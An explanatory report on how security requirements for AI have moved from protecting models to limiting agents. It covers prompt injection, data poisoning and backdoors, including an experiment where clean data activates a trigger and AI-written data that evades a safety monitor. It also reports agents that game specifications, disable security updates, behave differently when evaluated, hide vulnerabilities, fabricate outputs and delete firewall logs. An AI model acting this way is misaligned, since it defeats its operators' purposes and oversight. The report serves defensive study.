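# From protecting the model to limiting the agent: how security requirements for AI systems have changed

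## Models, agents and the basic ideas of access control

Security requirements for AI systems set out what organisations should or must do to prevent attackers and accidents from causing those systems to harm the people who rely on them. The earlier requirements concern the AI model itself: the data used to train it, the file that stores it and the hostile inputs that can fool it. Later ones concern AI agents, which are systems that send emails, change records or move money with little or no human involvement at each step, and they add limits on what the system may do. Much of the added material comes from access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource. Its main ideas are decades older than language models.

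The reason for the addition is that an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has a chance to check it. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a reader can check it before acting on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) documents legal briefs that cited nonexistent court decisions, but a lawyer had to file each brief and could have checked it first. The report also describes an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool, a kind of failure that leaves no draft for anyone to correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) singles out agents' ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to, as the difference between them and earlier generative AI.

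The contrast between chatbots and agents is easy to exaggerate. Readers don't catch every bad output from a chatbot, since people tend to trust text that sounds fluent and confident, and a company can make an agent wait for a human's approval. But a person reads a chatbot's output by default, whereas somebody has to build that check for an agent.

### From model to agent

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that computes with them. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the program on a huge body of examples, the training data, and gradually adjust the weights until the outputs improve. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and nobody can reliably tell from reading them what the model will do with a given input. An attacker who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. An attacker can also change the model's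 behaviour by tampering with the training data, without changing any code.

On its own, a large language model can only take in text and produce text. It becomes part of an agent when other software acts on its output. The developer gives the model descriptions of tools, which are functions outside the model such as searching a mailbox or making a payment. When the model's output specifies a tool and the inputs for it, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in the same way, as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop on a person's behalf. In its example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened,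 and save the summary in a text file. The user doesn't specify which searches to run or which messages to open, so the agent chooses them as it works.

Official descriptions are close to this one. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools. The request covers only systems that can affect "external state", which means making lasting changes outside the agent system, such as a payment. It does not cover a chatbot that only looks up documents before it answers.

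Tools have also become much easier to attach. Many developers now connect them through the Model Context Protocol, a common format from the AI company Anthropic. The protocol had roughly 50 public tool servers at its launch in November 2024 and more than 10,000 by December 2025, according to counts from its own community cited in *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026).

Once a language model is given tools, its most important weakness is that it can't dependably tell text it should obey from text it should only read. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email fetched by a tool all reach it as text. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the material so that the model treats it as an instruction. The injection is "indirect" when it arrives in a web page, an email or a tool's output. According to the *International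 AI Safety Report 2026*, indirect injection is hard to defend against because it travels in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls. Developers can't simply have the agent disregard every instruction it finds in such content. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a tool's documentation is also outside text, and it is supposed to change what the agent does. Useful instructions differ from hostile ones in where they came from and how far they alter the task.

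### Three controls older than agents

Much of the vocabulary of access control goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey of how a computer with many users can keep one user's information from another. They call the entity to which a system grants authorisations a principal, and treat it as the unit of accountability. A principal may be a person's account or a program's. Authenticating means verifying who is making a request, and authorising means granting access. A permission covers one particular form of access, so permission to read a file does not include permission to change it.

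Their airline example shows how permissions can depend on a person's job. A reservations clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the full passenger list for the flights that clerk handles. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservations clerk so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

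Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which generalises the point, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. They offered this and seven other design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A designer who breaks one should look again at the design, and may find that the breach is harmless. To apply least privilege, someone has to know what the job is before anyone can work out which privileges it needs.

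Another of the eight principles is that a lock with two keys is more secure than a lock with one, because no single accident or breach of trust can open it. Segregation of duties applies the same idea to business transactions. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, who worked at an accounting firm, gave its classic statement in computer security in 1987. They argued that military thinking about computer security had concentrated on secrecy, while companies worried at least as much about fraud and error in their records. They proposed that users should change important data only through programs that keep the data consistent, and that no one person should control every step of a sensitive transaction.

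Clark and Wilson illustrated the rule with a purchase. The steps are authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising the payment, which should go out only if the earlier steps are in order. If a different person performs each step, a false payment requires a conspiracy. Bookkeepers had worked this way long before computers, and Clark and Wilson added a model of how a computer system could enforce the practice.

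Zero trust, the newest of the three controls, is a response to the failure of defending company networks at the edge, where anyone who got past, including an attacker, had broad access inside. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST publication (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), compares this arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the terminal is then trusted. Zero trust shrinks the trusted area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. It aims to make accurate "least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that defenders assume is already compromised. A policy decision point rules on each request, using factors such as the requester's identity, the condition of the device, the time and earlier behaviour. A policy enforcement point then opens or closes the connection.

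John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester, though a group called the Jericho Forum had publicised the underlying idea in 2004. The name is slightly overstated, because a requester who passes the check does get access. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the stolen account could reach. Zero trust includes least privilege, as their definition shows, and adds to it by addressing when to check requests and what to take into account.

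### The assumption the three controls share

All three controls work on requests, and they depend on someone being able to say beforehand what sort of requests a principal ought to make. Wei and Xiong argue that sixty years of access-control design assume these requests are fixed by code that the principal trusts. The developer of a phone app, for example, builds it for a certain range of tasks and declares the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an analyst can then check the code to see whether the app's stated function requires those permissions. An agent instead receives a task in ordinary language, which may change halfway through, and puts together its sequence of actions as it goes, so there is no such code to analyse. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, start their survey of the field from the same difficulty, that agents choose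 their own paths while permissions and operating conditions may change around them.

Access control has always had to deal with people, who have no fixed code either. It relies instead on their being answerable for what they do. A clerk has a job description, can explain a decision to an auditor, and can be fired or prosecuted for misconduct. Clark and Wilson's point about conspiracy depends on this, since conspiracies are difficult largely because each member has something to lose. An AI agent has no fixed code and is not answerable in this way. The company that runs it is still answerable, but nobody there chose the particular action, and perhaps nobody will hear of it for weeks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five partner agencies and published in May 2026, says that governance designed for humans does not always translate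 to autonomous agents.

The assumption was never quite true, since ordinary programs also do things their owners did not intend. Security engineers have long known about the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent in much the same way. But when a conventional program misbehaves, an engineer can usually find and repair the flaw, and afterwards the program makes only the requests it should. Agents are open-ended by design, and companies deploy them, in Wei and Xiong's phrase, "for their unspecified behavior". The old controls can therefore rely less on the assumption, but this does not mean that they fail, and there is no reason to expect all three to be weakened equally.

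### Kinds of requirement, and how far they bind

To compare requirements, this report calls them model-centric if they protect training data, weights or the model's behaviour under hostile input, and action-centric if they govern what an AI system may do, with whose permission and under what check. These are analytical labels, not official terms, and a single document can contain both kinds of requirement. CAISI uses a similar scheme of model-level, agent system-level and human oversight controls, but it classifies controls by where they sit, so its categories do not exactly match the two used here. For example, CAISI lists prompt engineering, the careful wording of a model's instructions, at the agent system level, although it targets the model's behaviour.

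The word "requirement" also covers documents that vary widely in how binding they are. Laws are binding, and breaking them can lead to penalties. Standards, such as the one on AI security from the European standards organisation ETSI, are specifications that a recognised body has agreed through a formal procedure. Organisations adopt them by choice unless a contract or a law requires it. Guidelines are advice, such as the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners.

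In practice the classes overlap, and many "requirements" for AI agents are legally recommendations. A 2014 US statute on federal information security makes NIST responsible for standards and guidelines for federal systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* is one of those guidelines, but companies outside government can choose whether to follow it. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's practical companion to that guideline, includes a notice disclaiming any statutory authority.

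### An accounts-payable agent

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a manufacturer buys parts from a few hundred suppliers and uses an AI agent in its accounts payable office to pay their invoices. The agent has three tools. One reads the mailbox to which suppliers send their invoices, another looks up purchase orders, which record what the company agreed to buy, from whom and at what price, and the third makes payments. The agent pays invoices of up to 5,000 euros on its own and sends larger ones to an employee in the finance department. The finance manager has instructed it, in one sentence of plain English, to pay suppliers' invoices on time if they match a purchase order.

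A supplier of bearings emails an invoice for 3,200 euros. The agent reads the message and the attachment, finds an order number, looks up the order and confirms that the supplier, goods and price match. It then calls the payment tool with an amount and a bank account number, and the payment goes through without anyone at the company having read the email.

The firm could have bought a conventional invoice-matching program, which would follow the same steps every time and whose programmer could list every request it might make. A clerk would sometimes do something unexpected, such as telephoning the supplier about an odd figure, and could tell the manager why. The agent has as much freedom as the clerk to choose its steps. When an invoice lacks an order number, it may search older emails for one. When two invoices seem to cover the same delivery, it has to judge whether one is a duplicate.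 The firm wanted an agent to handle such cases, and it cannot write down in advance how each will go.

The agent's permission is therefore broader than the manager's intent. The manager meant it to pay only genuine bills for goods the company had ordered, once each and to the supplier's real account. But the permission covers any payment of up to 5,000 euros, including 4,900 euros sent to the wrong account. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes an access-control layer around agents, states that this approach cannot ensure the correct action, only that every action stays within the permissions granted.

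## Requirements that protect data, weights and inputs

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, is a good example of a full set of model-centric requirements. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Its 72 numbered provisions are grouped under 13 principles, which run from the design of a system to its disposal. Most provisions are requirements, marked by "shall", and the rest are recommendations, marked by "should".

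ETSI assigns its requirements mainly to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of its data. One organisation can belong to several groups. The manufacturer with the accounts-payable agent is a system operator, and it is also a developer if it built the agent itself or trained the model further on its own invoices.

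The standard follows the life cycle of a system, so provisions on the same asset appear in different places. Grouping them by asset makes it easier to see which attack each one addresses.

### Training data

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that the model learns what the attacker wants. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts these attacks by aim. Some make the model worse overall. Researchers attacked an early spam filter by filling spam with long runs of words from legitimate emails, so that the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked genuine mail. Other attacks change the model's answer only for a few targets. Backdoor attacks make the model give a wrong answer when the input contains a trigger. In a 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels,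 and the resulting classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to any image with the patch. A backdoored model can behave normally until the trigger appears, so an ordinary accuracy test may miss the backdoor.

Few cases have been documented outside the laboratory, because the attacker needs some control over training. In the cases NIST describes, the victims let their systems keep learning from strangers, which gave the strangers that control. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and the company took it down within about a day. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Someone submitted variants of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that pools information on malicious files, to make it misclassify the whole ransomware family.

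To counter poisoning, Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires developers, data custodians and system operators to apply checks and "sanitisation" to data and inputs, and to repeat them when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. This last requirement would have covered Tay's situation.

Sanitisation relies on poisoned examples looking different from normal ones. One early method discards any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. Later methods look for outliers, or cluster examples by how the model represents them internally. According to NIST, sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data, and less well against a stealthy attack. An attacker can therefore often avoid detection by settling for a weaker attack. Two of the standard techniques failed on malware classifiers when the poisoned examples carried correct labels.

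In addition to cleaning, ETSI requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it (Provision 5.2.4-2). The provision acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. These records do not prevent attacks, but if somebody reports a poisoned web page, developers can use them to check whether the model was trained on it. NIST describes a related technique, poison forensics, which traces a model's bad behaviour back to the training examples responsible.

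Training data can also need protection because it is private. Provision 5.1.3-1 recommends that threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system) address data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The last two attacks extract information about the training data from a finished model.

Model inversion works backwards from a model's outputs. An attacker with access to a face recognition model might keep adjusting an image until the model is as confident as possible that the image shows a particular person. The result can resemble the photographs in the training set, though NIST notes that inversion cannot directly reconstruct them.

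Membership inference has the narrower goal of finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. The simplest version uses the model's loss, a number that measures how far its answer is from the correct one. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that it was one of them. The attacker guesses that a record was in the set if its loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. In a method that takes more computation, the attacker trains thousands of imitation models, some with the record and some without, and uses them to learn to tell the two cases apart. NIST reports that the two methods have similar precision when the attacker can tolerate few false alarms. Revealing only that a record was in the set can still do harm. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, for example,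 it would disclose a patient's diagnosis.

Several ETSI provisions reduce this exposure. Data custodians must ensure that the intended use of a system suits the sensitivity of its training data (5.1.2-5). Developers must keep non-public training data inside separate training and development environments (5.2.2-3). These measures stop people from reading the data directly, but a deployed model can still reveal some of it in its answers, so ETSI also has provisions on outputs.

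### Weights

ETSI directly addresses the protection of weights in only one sentence. Where weights or training data could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" (5.2.1-4.2). This requirement is meant to prevent theft, but ETSI does not specify encryption, access lists or any level of resistance. The developers of a small invoice classifier and a frontier model would both comply by doing what seems proportionate, and an auditor would have little to measure either against.

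An attacker who steals a model's weights can study its internals and prepare attacks without sending the developer any queries. NIST also cites research that reconstructed training data from the parameters of small neural network classifiers. Protecting weights therefore protects training data too, at least to some extent.

Many developers publish their weights rather than keep them secret. Their users need to know that the file they downloaded is the one the developer released. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for model components that they make available to others. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a tiny change in the file produces a different string. Users compute the hash of their copy and compare it with the published one. If the two differ, someone has altered or replaced the file, or the download corrupted it.

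A hash cannot detect poisoning that took place before publication, because the developer may have unknowingly computed it from a model that already had a backdoor. ETSI partly covers this gap by requiring developers and system operators to re-evaluate any released model they intend to use (5.2.3-3). Operators who choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model must also justify the choice in writing (5.2.3-2). But an evaluation finds a backdoor only if it includes the trigger or the testers have some other way of recognising the backdoor. Most methods for inspecting a model were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger pattern. NIST also reports that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

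### Inputs and outputs

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI defines an adversarial attack broadly, as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. The classic case is evasion, in which an attacker makes small changes to an input so that the model misclassifies it. For example, stickers on a stop sign can cause a model to classify it as a speed limit sign.

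Real attackers often use cruder methods than researchers do. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. US prosecutors also alleged that a New Jersey man used wigs to get false driving licences past a face recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

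No developer knows how to comply with 5.1.2-2 completely. Adversarial training, the best-established defence, generates hostile examples during training and teaches the model the correct answers to them. This makes the model more resilient but usually less accurate on normal inputs. Most other defences have performed badly. NIST cites one study that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 published defences, in each case with attacks designed for the specific defence. ETSI acknowledges in provision 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls their owners apply. In practice, an auditor can check that a developer tested a system against known attacks, but not that the system will withstand new ones.

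Under Provision 5.2.2-2, a developer who offers outside customers or collaborators an API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model, must apply controls against attacks made through it. ETSI's example is a limit on the rate of access. An attacker who wants to copy a model's behaviour, or to poison a model that learns from its users, may need many queries, and limiting the rate makes these attacks slower and easier to notice. Rate limits do less against evasion. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, and some need none because the attacker develops the attack on a substitute model and then transfers it.

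The standard recommends, but does not require, that developers evaluate outputs to ensure that users cannot reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data (5.2.5-4). This is its most direct provision against inversion and membership inference. For example, a developer might find that the model returns precise confidence scores that users don't need, and remove them. An attacker could still use the answers alone, but would get less information from each query. The standard also recommends checking that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system (5.2.5-4.1).

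ETSI's introduction mentions indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that make AI different from other software, but no provision names it, so the general duty to withstand adversarial attacks has to cover it.

### How well the label fits

The standard is mostly model-centric, but one of its 72 provisions directly limits the permissions that an AI system holds elsewhere. When the system interacts with other systems or data sources, developers and operators must ensure that its permissions on them are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed" (5.1.2-6). This is the principle of least privilege, though the provision doesn't use the term. The term appears once in the standard, in the provision on separate environments for development and model tuning (5.2.2-3), which addresses who can reach the model and its training data.

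ETSI's definitions include neither "agent" nor "tool". ETSI defines an AI system as one that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions. Actions appear in a note to the definition of "prediction", according to which predictions "can be followed by" recommendations, decisions and actions. The standard still covers an agent built on a neural network, but it gives little guidance on the step between output and action, where the accounts-payable agent spends money.

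Other provisions apply to agents better than the definitions might suggest. Developers must manage the risk from functions that a system does not need, such as image processing in a multimodal model used only for text (5.1.3-1.2). Designers should build in the capability for human oversight (5.1.4-1), and technical measures to support it are mandatory where oversight is used to control risk (5.1.4-3). System operators must log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) and should analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour (5.4.2-2). An operator could read each of these provisions as applying to the payments a system makes as much as to the answers it gives. Many of the remaining provisions, such as those on staff training, incident plans and vulnerability disclosure, would suit almost any software.

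The label describes the standard's emphasis, and an organisation that took 5.1.2-6 seriously would already have done something important for its agents. But the provision is a single sentence, and it does not specify whether permissions should change from one task to the next, whether anything should check them again when the agent uses them, or who should approve an action that is permitted but risky.

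### Where the provisions came from

ETSI based the standard on the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025), which has the same 13 principles and nearly the same wording. The government wrote the code with a global standard in mind, and ETSI published a first version of the standard as a technical specification in April 2025. The code builds on *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British and American cyber security agencies, NCSC and CISA, published with partners from other countries in November 2023.

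Much of the text of the 2023 guidelines deals with supply chains, data and documentation. It advises treating third-party weights as untrusted code that could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. But NCSC and CISA also foresaw systems that act, and gave a few lines to AI components that "trigger actions", such as amending files or sending output to external systems. They advised developers to restrict the possible actions and, if necessary, to add fail-safes outside the AI. They also recommended least privilege to limit access to a system's functions. In the UK code, and later in the ETSI standard, the closest counterpart to the advice on actions is the provision on permissions. It is firmer, since it uses "shall", but it no longer mentions actions or fail-safes.

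NIST's taxonomy also contributed to this work by naming attacks and describing how well the defences work. ETSI lists an earlier edition among its references for assessing threats. In January 2026, NIST (2026) built on the taxonomy in a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. The outline selects and adapts relevant controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Each sample control lists the codes of the attacks it is meant to counter.

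The entry on least privilege shows that a classical access control can serve a model-centric purpose. It covers both human users and "non-human identities", a category in which NIST includes AI agents. NIST suggests giving training pipelines and monitoring programs their own identities, with access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. The attacks it cites are data poisoning and model poisoning.

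Predictive systems can have effects too. In one of the outline's two workflows, a model forecasts equipment failures and the system automates the maintenance orders; in the other, a model screens job applicants. NIST planned a separate volume for agents and a first public draft of the predictive volume by mid-2026. In October 2026, the project page still listed only the outline for predictive AI. The page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* because an executive order changed the government's terminology.

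### Why a trustworthy model still matters

These older requirements are still needed when an agent's actions are limited. If an agent's model has a backdoor, its requests still come from the right principal and may stay within its permissions. Suppose an attacker had trained the accounts-payable model to approve any invoice that contains a certain phrase. The payment tool would receive a normal request for less than 5,000 euros from the expected agent. The limit would cap the loss on each payment but not reveal the backdoor.

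Recent research suggests that such backdoors are harder to screen for than the provisions on data assume. Earlier work cited in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that an attacker does not need to control a fixed share of the training data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of very different sizes, however much clean data surrounded them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues also found that some poisoned data has almost no effect until someone adds clean data to it.

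In the main experiment, researchers told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of these answers, which contained numbers and no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German for 72 percent of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and for none that didn't.

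Longer training does not explain the result. When Clarke and colleagues trained the model on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture had needed, it still gave no German answers. Even with twenty times as many poisoned lists, but no clean ones, at most 4 percent of answers were in German. When the training set was fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was greatest with 30 percent of them poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

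Their explanation is that the clean data provides a contrast. In the poisoned set, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training cannot determine which of them goes with German, and it tends to attribute the trait to the task, the more prominent feature. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only remaining explanation. A simple regression model expresses the idea as

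L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

where L is the share of the trait that the model shows when it meets the trigger, P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, and c is much larger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones raises this to about 0.76. The match with the observed 72 percent means little, since they chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve. The formula does show why unrelated data, with q near zero, should have hardly any effect, and when they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions the German answers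 did indeed vanish.

The same pattern appeared when the team trained the model on a behaviour that matters more for security, cheating on a task's grading criteria. Each example had a system prompt that asked for cheating. After training on these examples alone, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, up from 4.3 percent before training. When cheating examples made up a fifth of the training set and clean answers made up the rest, the figure rose to 15.7 percent, but it stayed at 4.5 percent under an ordinary assistant prompt. In an image classifier, adding 9,000 clean digits to 500 poisoned ones raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8 to 60.5 percent on types of digit that the attackers had not poisoned.

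The models were small, and the researchers made the poisoned data themselves. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, full fine-tuning of larger models, or agents that make payments. One of their two language models also learned the German habit without any clean data once the poisoned set was large enough. Still, the conditions for the attack are not unusual. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own invoices has many clean, similar examples, and a batch of poisoned invoices from a single supplier would already share a trigger, the supplier's name.

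A check under provision 5.2.1-4.1 could find the poisoned batch harmless, even if it included training a test model on the batch. Reading each example more carefully may not help either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI model with enough attempts could write training data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small research model misaligned. Developers therefore need to test the model trained on the whole mixture. ETSI recommends new security testing after every major update (5.4.1-2), which is the right time to do this, although testers will still not know which trigger to try.

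### A false invoice and a sound model

Full compliance with the provisions on data and weights would still leave the manufacturer exposed to invoice fraud. Suppose its vendor has documented and cleaned all the training data, nobody has stolen the weights, the published hashes match, and the model has no backdoor. A fraudster breaks into the bearings supplier's email account and finds an order that the supplier has not yet billed. The fraudster then sends an invoice for 3,200 euros from the supplier's real address, with the correct order number, goods and price but a different bank account.

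The agent looks up the order, finds that everything matches, and pays, as a hurried clerk might have done. The email contains a false account number but no hidden instructions, and nobody has tampered with the model.

Provision 5.1.2-2 can fairly be read as requiring the system to withstand the invoice, which is an adversarial attack in ETSI's sense because the fraudster crafted it to produce an unintended outcome. But a manufacturer could not tell from the provision what to build. A better model would not be enough, because nothing in the email or the purchase order shows that the account is wrong. The supplier's correct bank details are in the company's records, which the agent has no tool for reading. The logs required by 5.4.2-1 would help an investigator only after the money had gone.

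Provision 5.1.2-6 comes closest to preventing the loss. The agent needs permission to make payments, so on an ordinary reading the manufacturer has complied. On a stricter reading, the agent only needs permission to pay accounts that the company has already verified, and a payment tool with that restriction would have blocked the payment however convincing the invoice was. But someone at the company would have had to think of the restriction, and the standard doesn't explain how to do that.

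## Requirements that limit what an agent may do

A manufacturer that wanted help restricting its payment tool would find more in guidance for agents. This guidance starts from what a system can do once its model has gone wrong. An early version of the idea came from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a community that publishes free guidance on software security. In 2023 it released its first list of the ten main risks to applications built on large language models.

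### Excessive agency

The eighth entry on that list, *LLM08*, is "Excessive Agency". OWASP defines it as a weakness that lets a language model's unexpected output turn into a damaging action, whether the cause is a prompt injection, a hallucination, a badly worded request from an honest user, or a poor model. A developer can therefore reduce excessive agency without knowing which fault to expect. Poisoning and evasion, by contrast, are specific ways of attacking a model.

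OWASP traces the weakness to three root causes. Excessive functionality means that a tool can do more than the application needs. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents may install a third-party tool that can also edit and delete them. With excessive permissions, a tool connects to another system through an account that has more access than the tool needs, such as a database account that can change records when the tool only reads them. Excessive autonomy means that the application carries out high-impact actions, such as deleting a user's files, without an independent check.

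In OWASP's main example, an assistant summarises a person's incoming email, but its mail tool can also send messages. An attacker's email contains instructions that lead the model to send spam from the user's account. The developer could have guarded against this without making the model harder to fool, by choosing a tool that only reads mail, connecting to the mail service with read-only access, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message. Limiting the sending rate would also have reduced the damage.

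The remedies suit the email example well because an agent can summarise email without being able to send it. The accounts-payable agent does need to make payments, so its developer can only restrict that dangerous function, not remove it. OWASP advises that the system receiving a request, rather than the language model, should decide whether to allow it. The payment system should therefore enforce the manufacturer's restriction to verified accounts.

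Excessive agency has since moved up the list, to sixth place in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* and to third in the 2026 edition. Only prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information now rank higher, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Part of the latest rise may be due to a new method, because OWASP (2026) tested its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents and supports the project, said in OWASP's announcement that the incident data most clearly matched the experts' opinions on this risk. The ranking is still not a count of incidents, and prompt injection kept first place despite a limited number of them, according to the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

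### The US request for information

CAISI limited its January 2026 request to systems that affect external state. It excluded both ordinary software flaws, such as faulty authentication, and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, leaving the new risks that come from putting a machine learning model inside a system that acts.

CAISI sorts these risks into three classes. The first is hostile data, which can reach the model during training, as in data poisoning, or while the agent is working, as in indirect prompt injection. The second is models with planted backdoors. The third is uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. CAISI's examples include specification gaming, in which a model meets its goal as stated but in a way that defeats the goal's purpose.

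The ETSI standard already covers hostile data and backdoors. Harm from an uncompromised model is a larger departure, because security teams usually begin by asking who the attacker is, and in this case there is no attacker. ETSI does address some accidents, since it requires systems to withstand unexpected inputs and system failure. But "failure" suggests a system that has stopped working properly, whereas an agent that games its specification may be pursuing the wrong result very effectively.

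The questions in the request also reflect the change. CAISI asked how developers could restrict an agent's access to its environment, and how far they could already undo unwanted actions. It noted that some developers already apply least privilege and zero trust to agents. Others use newer methods such as an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source so that the operator's outrank those in an email.

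CAISI then asked whether there are ways in which existing cybersecurity practices "may not be appropriate for the security of AI agent systems", as part of a question it told respondents to prioritise if they had little time. The request, which closed on 9 March 2026, placed no duty on anyone, but it shows that the US government's standards body considered the matter unsettled.

### The Five Eyes guidance

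The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. It is often called the Five Eyes guidance because the six agencies that produced it come from the five countries in that intelligence alliance: Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance divides the risks of agents into five categories and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

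Privilege risks come first, since an agent's permissions largely determine how much harm it can do. In the scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent, much like the manufacturer's, broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Detection is delayed because the logs record these actions as a trusted agent's normal work.

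Design and configuration risks come from how a system is set up. In the agencies' example, a customer support system keeps relying on authorisation decisions made when it started. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can therefore use account functions that should require a fresh check. Nothing separates this system from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those.

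Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways their developers did not expect. For instance, an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation, and may conceal vulnerabilities they have found.

Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools. A small flaw in coordination can lead agents to keep handing unclear subtasks to one another until computing resources run short. Some agents then make up outputs, which others accept as true. Accountability risks appear afterwards, when several agents have contributed to a wrong payment and nobody can establish which agent or design decision was responsible.

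The categories overlap, so they are more useful as prompts for a risk assessment than as a way of counting incidents. For example, the agencies illustrate behaviour risks with an insider who asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent, which has write access to nearly everything, deletes the logs even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. The same example could illustrate privilege risks, since the agent is a confused deputy with far too much access.

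### Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks

The agencies' strictest recommendation is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a low-value process.

If the agencies literally meant that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks, much of their other advice would be unnecessary. They recommend human approval for high-impact actions, and for high-stakes ones they want several agents to agree before a human approves. An organisation that kept its agents to low-risk work would seldom need either safeguard. The agencies also observe at the start that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Although they wrote "only", the most plausible reading is that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks. This fits their advice to increase access and autonomy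 in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand and when to pull back.

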